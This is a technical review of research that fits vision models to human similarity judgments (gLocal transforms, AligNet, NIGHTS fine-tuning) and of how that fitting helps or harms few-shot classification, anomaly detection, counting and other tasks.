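Steering a model toward people's general judgments might help on tasks that nobody chose in advance, because those judgments draw on many properties. Steering it toward people's judgments of size should help mainly on tasks where size matters. Even general judgments will suit some tasks better than others. Medin and colleagues describe research in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts grouped them by underlying principles. A model that matched the novices would resemble most people more closely than one that matched the experts, but it would probably be worse at physics.

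### Why a correlation doesn't predict what steering will do

The favourable evidence above comes from comparing different models, which can't show what happens when someone changes the alignment of one model. For instance, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models trained first on a larger version of ImageNet were more aligned with people and better at few-shot learning. The extra data may have caused both improvements. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two models can reach the same accuracy after learning from very different data.

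A small example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that a model's alignment *A* and its few-shot ability *F* both depend on the quality of its training data *D*, plus unrelated accidents *u* and *v*:

*A* = *D* + *u*  
*F* = *D* + *v*

If *D*, *u* and *v* are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between alignment (*A*) and ability (*F*) is 0.5. Alignment then predicts 25% of the variation in ability, a little more than the 20% in the real data. But steering a finished model can't change *D*, the data it learned from. It raises *A* by changing *u*, so *F* doesn't change.

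The U-shape has the same limitation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found it by comparing 491 finished models, and a single model need not follow it when steered. They warn that raising a model's alignment from low to medium can damage its performance, and suggest that it may be better not to try if high alignment is unachievable. But a BEiT model steered toward human judgments might lose its few-shot ability, keep it or improve.

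Studdiford and colleagues came closer to an intervention by comparing saved versions of a few language models from successive stages of training. Alignment tended to rise after the models trained on example answers, and again after they trained on people's preferences between answers. This suggests that instruction tuning can make a model more human-like, but it doesn't show that becoming more human-like improved anything else, because the same training also changed much else about the models. The researchers describe their evidence as only correlational.

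Steering could also do harm that a comparison of existing models would not reveal. A classifier that becomes human-like during ordinary training still has to tell its training categories apart, including the many dog breeds in ImageNet, but a transform fitted only to human triplets does not. If people's choices never depend on the difference between a beagle and a foxhound, the transform can erase that difference without fitting the triplets any worse. This may partly explain why fitting vision models to human choices alone made them worse at learning from few examples.

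## What does pulling a vision model toward human judgments do to its other abilities?

Researchers can isolate the effect of alignment by testing the same network before and after it, which keeps the training data and network size constant. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* and found that alignment can either help or harm performance on other tasks. They fitted several transforms to the same human choices, and two made the network agree with people almost equally often. One lowered the network's accuracy on new classes, learned from five examples each, from 67.7% to 47.6%, while the other raised it to 69.9%. The two transforms differed in how strongly the fitting procedure held the network to its original representations.

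### Reweighting a network's features

The approach goes back to Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They suspected that image classifiers already compute the features people use to judge similarity and merely give them the wrong weights. If *f*<sub>ik</sub> is the value of feature *k* for image *i*, they modelled the similarity of two images as

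*s*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> *f*<sub>ik</sub> *f*<sub>jk</sub>

and used regression to find the weights *w*<sub>k</sub> that best reproduced human ratings. With every weight equal to 1, this is the similarity in the unmodified network.

The ratings came from more than 1,200 online workers, who scored pairs of photographs from 0 to 10. The photographs were in six sets of 120: animals, cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Before reweighting, VGG, the classifier that predicted the ratings best, explained 58% of the variation for animals and 19% for furniture. After reweighting, it explained 84% and 67% on pairs held back from the fitting. Some of that improvement came from fitting on other pairs that contained the same photographs. When every test photograph was new, VGG explained 74% and 35%.

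The weights were of little use outside the set that produced them. Weights learned from animals explained 2% of the variation for furniture, while VGG explained 19% without reweighting. The published figures show the same pattern in all 30 pairings of a training set with a different test set. Peterson and colleagues expected this, because photographs of animals carry information about only a few of the network's thousands of features. Their regression also penalised large weights, so a feature that never helped with animals would have ended up with a weight near zero, even if it mattered for furniture.

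Training on all six sets at once worked much better, doubling the explained variation from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report 53% to 63% when they trained on five sets and predicted the sixth. These scores would be good evidence of transfer to unseen kinds of object if they describe the sixth set, but they may describe the other five. The score for fruit is 63%, although weights trained on fruit itself reached only 53%. The score for animals, the easiest set, is the lowest and is below that of unmodified VGG. Leaving out the easiest set would be expected to lower the score if it described the other five.

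In a further experiment, Peterson and colleagues sorted new photographs into clusters using either the original or the reweighted similarities, then asked 2,880 people to learn the clusters as categories by trial and error. People learned the reweighted clusters more easily. When the similarities came from older, hand-designed image features instead of a deep network, reweighting made the clusters harder to learn. So the ratings carried over to human category learning, at least for deep networks, but Peterson and colleagues did not test whether reweighting made the network itself better or worse at recognising anything.

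### Three transforms for the same human choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the THINGS triplets instead of the six sets of ratings, and replaced the individual weights with a full matrix *W*, which can mix features as well as rescale them. For a representation of 768 numbers, the matrix has 589,824 entries, compared with 768 weights. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and found that a full matrix predicted people's choices about new images better than individual weights did. A full matrix also gives the fitting procedure many more ways to alter what the network represents.

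Each transform turns a representation *x* into *Wx* + *b*, where *b* is a constant shift, and similarity is the product of two transformed representations, *S*<sub>ij</sub> = (*Wx*<sub>i</sub> + *b*) · (*Wx*<sub>j</sub> + *b*). In a triplet of *a*, *b* and *c*, the odds that people pair *a* with *b* rather than with *c* are then

exp(*S*<sub>ab</sub> − *S*<sub>ac</sub>).

Applying this to all three pairs and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives the formula already used for THINGS choices. The alignment loss measures how badly the model predicts *n* recorded choices:

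*L*<sub>align</sub> = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(the pair that people chose).

It is about 1.10 for a model that guesses and approaches 0 for one that predicts every choice with certainty.

All three transforms minimise this loss but add different penalties.

**The naive transform** minimises *L*<sub>align</sub> + λ‖*W*‖², where ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix *W* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every entry toward zero to prevent overfitting, but it does nothing to keep the result close to the original network.

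**The global transform** minimises *L*<sub>align</sub> + λ min<sub>c</sub>‖*W* − *cI*‖², where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by *cI* scales the whole space evenly, so it doesn't change which items are near which. The best *c* is the mean of *W*'s diagonal entries, because *c* affects only those entries and the mean minimises the total squared distance to a set of values. The penalty is therefore the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which mix features, plus the squared deviations of the diagonal entries from their mean, which measure how unequally *W* scales the features.

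The two penalties differ most when λ is large. The global transform then leaves the similarity structure unchanged, while the naive one shrinks all representations toward a single point. Avitan and Golan found that a strong pull toward zero can make a model agree with people less than it did with no transform, so they switched to the scaled identity.

**The gLocal transform** (short for global-local) keeps the global penalty and adds a term that protects each image's neighbours. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed this term from ImageNet pictures, so it needed no further human judgments. For each picture, they converted its cosine similarities to all the others into shares that sum to 1, with the nearest pictures getting the largest shares. They did this before and after the transform and penalised the difference:

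*L*<sub>local</sub> = −(1/(*m*² − *m*)) Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> σ<sub>ij</sub> log σ′<sub>ij</sub>.

Here *m* is the number of pictures, σ<sub>ij</sub> is the share of picture *j* among the neighbours of picture *i* in the original network, and σ′<sub>ij</sub> is its share after the transform. Because close neighbours have large shares, moving them is expensive, while rearranging distant pictures costs little. The full objective is

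(1 − α)*L*<sub>align</sub> + α*L*<sub>local</sub> + λ min<sub>c</sub>‖*W* − *cI*‖².

Muttenthaler and colleagues chose α and λ by how well the resulting model agreed with people on held-out objects, not by its results on other tasks, so any gains on those tasks don't come from tuning for them. Both values were 0.1 for the two CLIP models whose settings they describe. A later method, AligNet, builds on their method.

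### How fitting human choices erases detail

A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a network describes each object with two features. The first is positive for animals and negative for tools, and the second is positive for smooth surfaces and negative for curly ones. Beagle is (1, 1), poodle is (1, −1) and hammer is (−1, 1). The similarity is 0 between the two dogs, 0 between beagle and hammer, and −2 between poodle and hammer. People say that the hammer is the odd one out, and the model gives that choice a probability of

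1 / (1 + 1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) = 0.47.

The second feature lowers the probability because it makes the beagle resemble the hammer. Deleting it raises the dogs' similarity to each other to 1 and makes the hammer's similarity to each dog −1, which increases the probability to 0.79. But it also makes the beagle and the poodle identical, so no classifier could tell them apart, however many labelled pictures it had.

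Deletion isn't the only way to agree with people here. Multiplying the first feature by √2 and keeping the second gives a probability of 0.87, and the two dogs stay distinct:

| Change to the features | Probability of the human choice | Cosine of beagle and poodle | Naive penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Delete the second | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stretch the first by √2 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.09 |

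The naive penalty is lowest for deletion and highest for stretching. With λ at 0.1, the alignment loss plus the naive penalty is 0.34 for deletion and 0.44 for stretching, so deletion has the lowest total even though it predicts human judgments less well. With the global penalty, stretching has the lowest total, at 0.15 compared with 0.29 for deletion.

A transform of a real network would rarely delete a feature completely. More often it would shrink the feature, and a new classifier could recover it with a very large weight. But the classifiers in these experiments are trained with a penalty on large weights, and five examples per class provide little evidence to outweigh that penalty.

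Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. For each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, they found the nearest other picture in the original network and checked whether it was still the nearest after each transform. The nearest picture stayed the same in 76.3% of cases with gLocal, 73.7% with global and only 12.2% with naive. In the examples they inspected, the naive transform seemed to have kept only the kind of thing a picture showed. The original and gLocal versions still responded to pose, colour and the number of objects.

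Human judgments can correct a network's mistakes about which objects are similar, but correcting them carelessly can erase useful distinctions. In the original network, a cat was slightly closer to a traffic light (cosine distance 0.285) than an otter was to a warthog (0.305). The naive transform increased the first distance to 1.379, but it also shrank the second to 0.006, about a fiftieth of its original value. With gLocal, the distances were 0.982 and 0.382, so the otter and the warthog were much closer to each other than the cat was to the traffic light, but still easy to tell apart.

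Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same division across the whole representation. They separated the ten directions along which the ImageNet pictures varied most from the remaining 758. The gLocal version was more like the naive version than like the original network in the top ten directions, but more like the original in the rest.

### What changed on other tasks

The researchers measured the practical effects with two kinds of task. For five-shot classification, they trained a simple classifier on the network's representations of five labelled pictures per class, and averaged its accuracy over six datasets. For anomaly detection, they gave the network pictures of one normal class, such as cats, and scored each new picture by its average distance from the five nearest normal ones. They then used AUC to measure how well these scores separate anomalies from normal pictures.

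These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on WIT, OpenAI's collection of captioned pictures:

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS triplets | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Five-shot classification, average accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection, average AUC | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Pictures that kept their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |

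Both transforms closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the original network's agreement with people and the best possible agreement. But the naive transform lowered the network's five-shot classification accuracy by 20 percentage points, while gLocal raised it by 2. The naive transform lowered accuracy by the same amount in a version of the network trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures, and by 12 points in a smaller CLIP network.

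The naive transform harmed anomaly detection less consistently. It improved detection in both networks trained on WIT and worsened it only in the LAION-2B version, from 94.8% to 93.1%. This may be because most anomalies in these tests belong to a different broad category from the normal class. In CIFAR-100, for example, the 100 classes form 20 groups of five, so if one class is normal, 95 of the other 99 belong to a different group. A network that no longer distinguished classes within a group could still detect most of those anomalies.

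The gLocal gains in anomaly detection were largest when the network had to generalise within a group. In one test, the normal pictures came from three classes of a CIFAR-100 group and the new pictures from the other two, and the AUC rose from 73.7% to 87.1%. These results are not fully independent of the few-shot results, because average performance on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.85 across all the networks and transforms.

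The neighbour term contributed surprisingly little to these results. CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 69.9% in five-shot classification and 95.5% in anomaly detection with the global transform, which lacks the term. These scores are essentially the same as with gLocal, so in this network, shrinking toward the original representation rather than toward zero seems to have prevented nearly all the damage. The term made somewhat more difference in a few other networks, but not always for the better.

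### Why other similarity tests did not reveal the damage

Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared the transformed networks with three sets of human judgments that had played no part in the fitting. Two came from people arranging pictures on a screen, and the third was the pairwise ratings from Peterson and colleagues. The scores are rank correlations between the network's similarities and people's:

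| Human judgments | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of 118 pictures | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Arrangements of 144 pictures | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Pairwise ratings | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

The correlations roughly doubled, which is impressive transfer by the usual standards. But the naive transform did as well as gLocal on every dataset, so these results alone give no reason to suspect that one of the two networks had lost much of its ability to learn new classes.

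The composition of the tests helps explain this. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the 144 pictures as three examples each of 48 kinds of object, so only 144 of the 10,296 pairs (1.4%) show two objects of the same kind. A network could fail to tell apart objects of the same kind and still get nearly the full correlation. The THINGS triplets are similar because they combine random objects, so people mostly choose by broad category and seldom have to compare two breeds of dog.

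A more recent result also suggests that the THINGS score depends heavily on broad categories. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained only on very coarse labels matched the THINGS choices better than a network trained on 1,000 classes, and better than the pretrained models in the comparison, which included CLIP. If a network can reach the top score without learning fine distinctions, the score is a poor test of whether a transform has removed them.

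### Where the gains run out

gLocal helps less as the classes become finer. The table shows the change in five-shot accuracy, in percentage points, for CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on three collections of captioned pictures and for ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Datasets with broad classes come first.

| Dataset | CLIP on WIT | CLIP on LAION-400M | CLIP on LAION-2B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
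| Entity-13 (13 broad classes) | +6.6 | +3.7 | +5.3 | +9.9 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad classes) | +3.1 | +3.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad groups | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, all 100 classes | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | +1.3 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −2.9 |
| DTD (textures) | +0.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.5 |

On the two Entity datasets, the classifier has to recognise a broad class from members it has never seen. For example, it might learn "dog" from a few breeds and be tested on others. This favours a network that places all dogs together, which training on the human choices encourages. Telling apart textures such as "striped" and "dotted" depends on details that people probably don't use when choosing between a cat, a lamp and a banana.

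Networks trained on ImageNet did worse with gLocal than the CLIP networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four of them, and gLocal improved all four on Entity-13 and two on Entity-30. It lowered the accuracy of every network on each of the other four datasets, by more than 7 points in the worst case. Average anomaly detection performance also fell by 2 to 5 points in all four networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe these effects as little or no improvement, which seems to understate the declines.

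The size of the loss may depend on details of the fitting. With gLocal, ResNet-50's average in anomaly detection falls from 93.0% to 89.6% in the published results, but rises to 93.2% in the version sent to reviewers, *Supplementary material for “Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments”*. The global transform gives 93.2% in both versions. The harm from gLocal to ResNet-50 is therefore less well established than the 20-point harm from the naive transform to CLIP.

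Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that gLocal works only if a network already represents the concepts people use. A linear transform can stretch, shrink and combine features, but it can't supply one that is missing. In the example with the dogs and the hammer, the transform would have had nothing to stretch if the network had no feature that separates animals from tools. CLIP learned from captions, which mention many properties that ImageNet's class labels leave out, so it may have already represented more of the concepts people use. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

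Even for CLIP, the benefit depended on the classifier. The researchers repeated the five-shot tests with Tip-Adapter, which combines the labelled pictures with CLIP's knowledge of the class names. For the WIT version of CLIP ViT-L/14, gLocal then raised accuracy on the 100 CIFAR classes from 45.8% to 64.5%, but the simple classifier had reached 72.2% without any transform. For the LAION-400M version, gLocal lowered accuracy with Tip-Adapter on all six datasets.

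### Did the human judgments cause the gains?

Two checks suggest that the gains came from the human judgments, and not simply from fitting a transform or from the more than one million ImageNet pictures used in the neighbour term. First, the researchers set α to 1, which removes the human choices from the objective and keeps everything else, and performance on the other tasks did not improve. Second, they repeated the whole procedure with wrong answers, replacing the object that people had picked as the odd one out in every triplet with one of the other two at random. Depending on the network, the resulting transform either changed almost nothing or made performance worse, and it always did much worse than gLocal.

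The content of the human choices therefore mattered, but it is unclear whether the training data had to be human similarity judgments. The Entity datasets take their broad classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words in which a beagle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. People used much the same categories when they chose between random objects. Training on the choices and testing on the classes is still transfer, since the pictures and the task are different, but both reward a network for grouping things by broad category. Fitting the same transform to WordNet's categories, without any similarity judgments, would show how much the human choices add.

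## Does it matter which human judgments a model is trained on?

The transforms in the last section left the network frozen and used a single collection of human choices. Two later projects fine-tuned vision models, each on a different kind of human judgment. AligNet starts from THINGS, in which people mostly compare unrelated objects. The other project used NIGHTS, in which people compare slightly different versions of the same picture. AligNet mainly helped models group things by broad category and learn from very few examples. Training on NIGHTS helped them count objects and find a particular garment, but lowered their accuracy on most tests of ordinary image classification. The choice of judgments probably explains part of this contrast, though the two projects also trained and tested their models differently.

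### How AligNet extends the THINGS choices

THINGS contains millions of human choices but only 1,854 pictures, a small set for fine-tuning a network with tens of millions of weights. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training one model to imitate human choices and using it to label many more pictures. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

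The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers fitted a linear transform to it, using the same penalty as the global transform but a different target. The transform raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Most triplets in THINGS have only one recorded answer, which isn't enough to tell how divided people would be. The researchers therefore first used VICE, the method for extracting concepts from such choices, to estimate the probability that people would pick each pair. The target for a triplet might then be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0 and 0.

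These softer targets also give the fitting a place to stop. If the target is a single choice, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that choice approaches 1, so there is always some reward for pushing the objects further apart. With estimated probabilities *p* and model probabilities *q*, the loss for a triplet is

Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> log(*p*<sub>k</sub> / *q*<sub>k</sub>),

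where *k* runs over the three pairs. This is zero when the model is exactly as uncertain as people are, and any further separation increases it.

The transformed teacher then sorted about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into clusters. The researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each. Finally, they fine-tuned other pretrained models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. The students' loss has the same form as the teacher's, plus a penalty

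λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the student's original weights and θ for its current ones. Like the global penalty, it pulls the model toward its starting point.

Using a teacher model turned out to be necessary. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two student models directly on the THINGS choices, almost every setting they tried lowered accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class. These students' choices on THINGS also matched people's less often than those of the AligNet versions. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Cutting the number of AligNet triplets or pictures a hundredfold preserved most of the benefit, so AligNet's advantage doesn't depend on having ten million labels.

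### Judgments at three levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset called Levels, in which 473 online participants picked the odd one out from triplets of ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine triplets show three examples of the same kind, and class-boundary triplets show two of one kind and one of another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when its choice matches the majority's.

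They also ran a control in which the teacher was the original SigLIP, without the transform. The students still learned from ImageNet triplets labelled by a large model, but no THINGS choices influenced the labels. This table gives averages over the seven students, worked out from the published scores:

| Kind of triplet | Original models | Control without human choices | AligNet | One person against the others |
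|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

The human choices account for a little over half of the gain on coarse triplets and about a third of the gain on each of the other kinds. That pattern fits with THINGS, where the comparisons are broad. Their contribution on fine triplets is more surprising. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that combining people's broad categories with the teacher's existing knowledge of detail gives a better similarity structure at every level, but they didn't test this explanation. One student, DINOv1, gained nothing on fine triplets, and the control made it worse.

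Before alignment, the largest ordinary classifier, ViT-L, scored 93.7% on class-boundary triplets but only 35.5% on coarse ones, barely better than guessing. Its representations separated its training categories but captured almost nothing about how those categories relate to each other. In a smaller version of the same classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that share their textures and backgrounds. AligNet moved the lizards toward other animals.

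AligNet's coarse score is higher than the human one, but a model can exceed the human score by predicting the most common choice, so this doesn't mean that AligNet judges similarity better than people do. Suppose 70% of people would choose one picture as the odd one out and 30% another. A model that always chooses the more popular picture matches the majority of five people 84% of the time. A single person matches the majority of the other four only about 61% of the time (breaking ties at random), because that person is sometimes in the minority.

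Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both text and pictures. It scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets and 89.9% on class-boundary ones. On fine triplets, it beat five of the seven students, so the paper's conclusion that such models do substantially worse than AligNet holds only for coarse and class-boundary triplets.

### Uncertainty and response times

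A model can choose the same picture as people while being far more confident than they are. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about a triplet by its entropy, −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>. The entropy is about 1.10 when all three pairs are equally likely and about 0.11 when one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. They compared it with people's response times, whose median was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds for coarse ones.

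In the original models, entropy was almost unrelated to response time on coarse triplets (correlations of −0.01 to 0.18). After AligNet, the correlations rose to roughly 0.4 to 0.5, though the main text and supplement give somewhat different values. Disagreement among the five participants correlated with response time at only 0.33, perhaps because five answers are too few to measure disagreement well.

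This correlation is better evidence of transfer than another odd-one-out score, because nobody trained the models on response times. It is partly expected, since the teacher learned from estimates of how divided people are, and people tend to respond more slowly when they disagree. AligNet improved the correlation more than the control did for every student, and the control made it worse for DINOv2.

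### How much of the practical gain comes from people?

With one labelled example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets included birds, flowers, pets and scenes. With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for a small classifier, 6.3 for a medium one and 8.3 for a large one.

The before-and-after comparison greatly overstates how much the human judgments improved one-shot learning. In the control, students of the unaligned teacher showed most of the same improvement in one-shot accuracy. The human judgments added a small but statistically significant amount, and Muttenthaler and colleagues credit the overall gain largely to the teacher and the distillation method. A strong model's similarity structure is useful to a student even if that structure isn't especially human.

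AligNet also improved every model on BREEDS, a group of broad-category tests. These include Entity-13 and Entity-30, which gLocal also tended to help. The teacher improved too when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own labels, and some students outperformed it on Entity-30. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that the human choices matter more here than the teacher does. They may be right, but the control with an unaligned teacher would test this more directly, and they report it only for one-shot learning and measures of human-likeness.

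BREEDS may also be close to the training task. The researchers trained one network from random weights on AligNet labels alone. On two BREEDS tests, Entity-13 and Entity-30, it did as well as the pretrained students after AligNet. But with one example per class on ImageNet, it reached about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. This suggests that training on the labels is enough for the broad categories in these BREEDS tests, but can't replace ordinary training for finer distinctions.

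Results on unusual pictures varied more. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool most classifiers, rose by 5.6 points on average. Average accuracy also rose on blurred or noisy photographs and on drawings and sculptures, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse on these. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on all these tests and sometimes lost accuracy. If this pattern holds for other strong models, AligNet will help less as the models it starts from improve.

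Muttenthaler and colleagues also examined what the human choices changed within a single category. They picked 200 pairs of same-category pictures on which the AligNet version of a classifier disagreed most with its control, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were. The ratings correlated with AligNet's similarities at 0.64 and with the control's at −0.12, and every participant agreed more with AligNet than with the control on average. It is hard for both models to do well on pairs chosen for their disagreement, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary pairs. The instructions also favoured AligNet, because they told people to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, while the control seemed to rely on features such as colour and style.

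### Training on nearly identical pictures

People judging NIGHTS had good reason to use the visual features that those instructions excluded. Each of its roughly 20,000 triplets consists of a computer-generated reference picture and two variations. The three usually show much the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour, shape or the number of objects. People chose which variation looked more like the reference, and the dataset keeps only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed. Researchers first used NIGHTS to make DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look.

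Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, asked whether models trained this way also become better at other things. They fine-tuned five models and an ensemble with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. If *d*<sub>chosen</sub> and *d*<sub>other</sub> are the cosine distances from the reference to the two variations, the loss for a triplet is

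max(0, 0.05 − (*d*<sub>other</sub> − *d*<sub>chosen</sub>)).

If the chosen picture is at a distance of 0.20 and the other is at 0.22, the loss is 0.03. Once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet stops changing the model.

They then compared each model with its original version on several tasks:

| Task | Effect of training on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Counting the objects in a picture | Smaller error in 35 of 36 comparisons |
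| Finding a shop's photo of a garment in a customer's photo | Better in all 18 comparisons |
| Segmentation (labelling each part of a picture) | Better in 16 of 20 comparisons |
| Estimating the distance to each part of a scene | Better in 27 of 36 comparisons |
| Classifying natural images | Worse in 35 of 42 comparisons |

These comparisons aren't independent, because many are different scores for the same predictions. The size of the effect also varied. In the garment test, training raised the accuracy of the ensemble's first guess from 13.5% to 23.4%, but raised one of the CLIP models only from 14.9% to 16.9%. DINOv2's average counting error fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84 on simple computer-generated scenes, and from 57.5 to 44.9 on a dataset of photographs that can contain hundreds of objects. The improvement on the photographs is large, but the model still counts them poorly.

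The benefits in segmentation and depth estimation came mostly from DINO, which improved on all ten segmentation scores and 17 of 18 depth scores. DINOv2 improved on only six of the segmentation scores and ten of the depth scores. Sundaram and colleagues note that some of the segmentation datasets were used in DINOv2's original training, so fine-tuning may have shifted the model away from images it already handled well.

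Image models trained on NIGHTS also helped a separate language-and-vision model, OpenFlamingo, classify pictures. For each new picture, the image model found the three most similar labelled pictures, and the researchers added these to OpenFlamingo's prompt. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, including medical images of the retina. It also rose when the researchers replaced OpenFlamingo with a newer model.

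Several of these gains make sense given what people were judging. NIGHTS triplets often differ in the number of objects, so a model that ignores number will get some of them wrong. Matching a shirt across two photographs likewise depends on its shape and pattern. But emphasizing such features can hurt when the task is to name a category. Two dogs of different breeds in the same pose may look more alike than two beagles in different poses, and a model trained to give weight to pose might then group the two different breeds. The classification losses reached 6.7 points, and five of the seven improvements were on a single dataset.

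### The same training with other judgments

Any further training might improve a model a little, whichever judgments it uses, so Sundaram and colleagues repeated their procedure with 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources, the same number they had used from NIGHTS. The THINGS triplets show unrelated objects, and the BAPPS triplets show small patches of pictures with distortions such as blurring. The researchers made the third set from ImageNet's category labels, so it involved no similarity judgments.

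Fine-tuning on NIGHTS gave the best results in counting, garment retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. BAPPS and ImageNet triplets made little difference to counting and retrieval, and THINGS made both worse. On selected classification datasets, the original model usually beat every fine-tuned version, and BAPPS or ImageNet triplets often reduced performance less than NIGHTS did.

This comparison is good evidence that the gains depend on the training data, but weaker evidence that they depend on people's answers, because the pictures changed along with the answers. Perhaps any sensible rule for comparing near-identical pictures would teach a model to notice pose and the number of objects. Sundaram and colleagues did check that exposure to computer-generated pictures wasn't enough to explain the gains, since one of their models, SynCLR, had originally learned from such pictures and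 still improved. But none of the comparisons kept the NIGHTS pictures and replaced the human answers, as the gLocal experiment did with THINGS.

### Why did THINGS help in one project and hurt in the other?

AligNet gets all its human information from THINGS, yet training directly on THINGS made Sundaram and colleagues' models worse. Sundaram and colleagues favour an explanation based on granularity, meaning how fine the distinctions in the judgments are. For example, the judgment that a cat is more like a dog than a candelabra doesn't help a model count cats. They suggest that NIGHTS works well because its images differ at a level between raw visual distortions and abstract categories.

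But how a model learns from the judgments also matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fine-tuning on THINGS without the teacher was harmful too. They were testing classification, where broad categories should help, so at least some of the harm probably comes from fine-tuning on choices about so few pictures. Sundaram and colleagues kept the settings that earlier work had used for NIGHTS, and those settings may not suit THINGS.

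The two projects also protected the models' original structure in different ways. AligNet changed the whole network and greatly altered its coarse similarities, but it penalised moving away from the original weights and learned from a teacher that had a similar constraint. The NIGHTS models had no such penalty and relied instead on LoRA's small number of trainable weights, the loss reaching zero, and keeping the version that did best on held-out judgments. Even so, garment retrieval improved quickly at first but declined after about 1,000 training steps, just over one pass through the data, though it stayed above the original model's level. A model can therefore keep learning from human judgments after the benefit to other tasks has started to shrink.

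Muttenthaler and colleagues tested five AligNet models on BAPPS to check for damage to low-level vision. Scores all changed by less than two points, mostly upward, although DINOv1 became worse at judging some distortions. This is only partly reassuring, because the test used the models' early layers and AligNet changes the later ones more.

The number of labelled examples may also explain part of the disagreement about classification. AligNet's gains came with one or ten examples per class, where it is very useful for the model to already group unfamiliar animals correctly. Sundaram and colleagues trained their classifiers on far more labels, and the original models already scored above 90% on several datasets. A classifier with that many labels can learn the categories from them, so a better starting representation would help less and any loss of detail would matter more. Neither group ran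 the other's tests, so we don't know whether AligNet improves counting or whether NIGHTS helps with one-shot learning.

*Beginning with You* (2025) takes a different approach to protecting structure, using the human judgments before the model has learned anything else. It trains the image half of a CLIP model on NIGHTS for 32 passes, then on captioned pictures, and reports that this improves the representations. The later training can restore any distinction missing from NIGHTS, but it could also undo some of the human influence.

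### Brain recordings and interpretable features

Human-aligned vision models may also be useful for studying people. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that they make it easier to use recordings of a person's brain activity to identify the picture they were looking at. A common method is to predict the picture's representation from the recording, then find the picture whose representation is closest to the prediction. An aligned model would help if its representations depend more than an unaligned model's on the features of a picture that affect brain activity.

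This is transfer to a distant measure of human-likeness, but it is little evidence that the model has kept its other abilities. Brain recordings are noisy and may not capture the difference between two similar flowers, so a model could lose the ability to tell them apart and still improve decoding.

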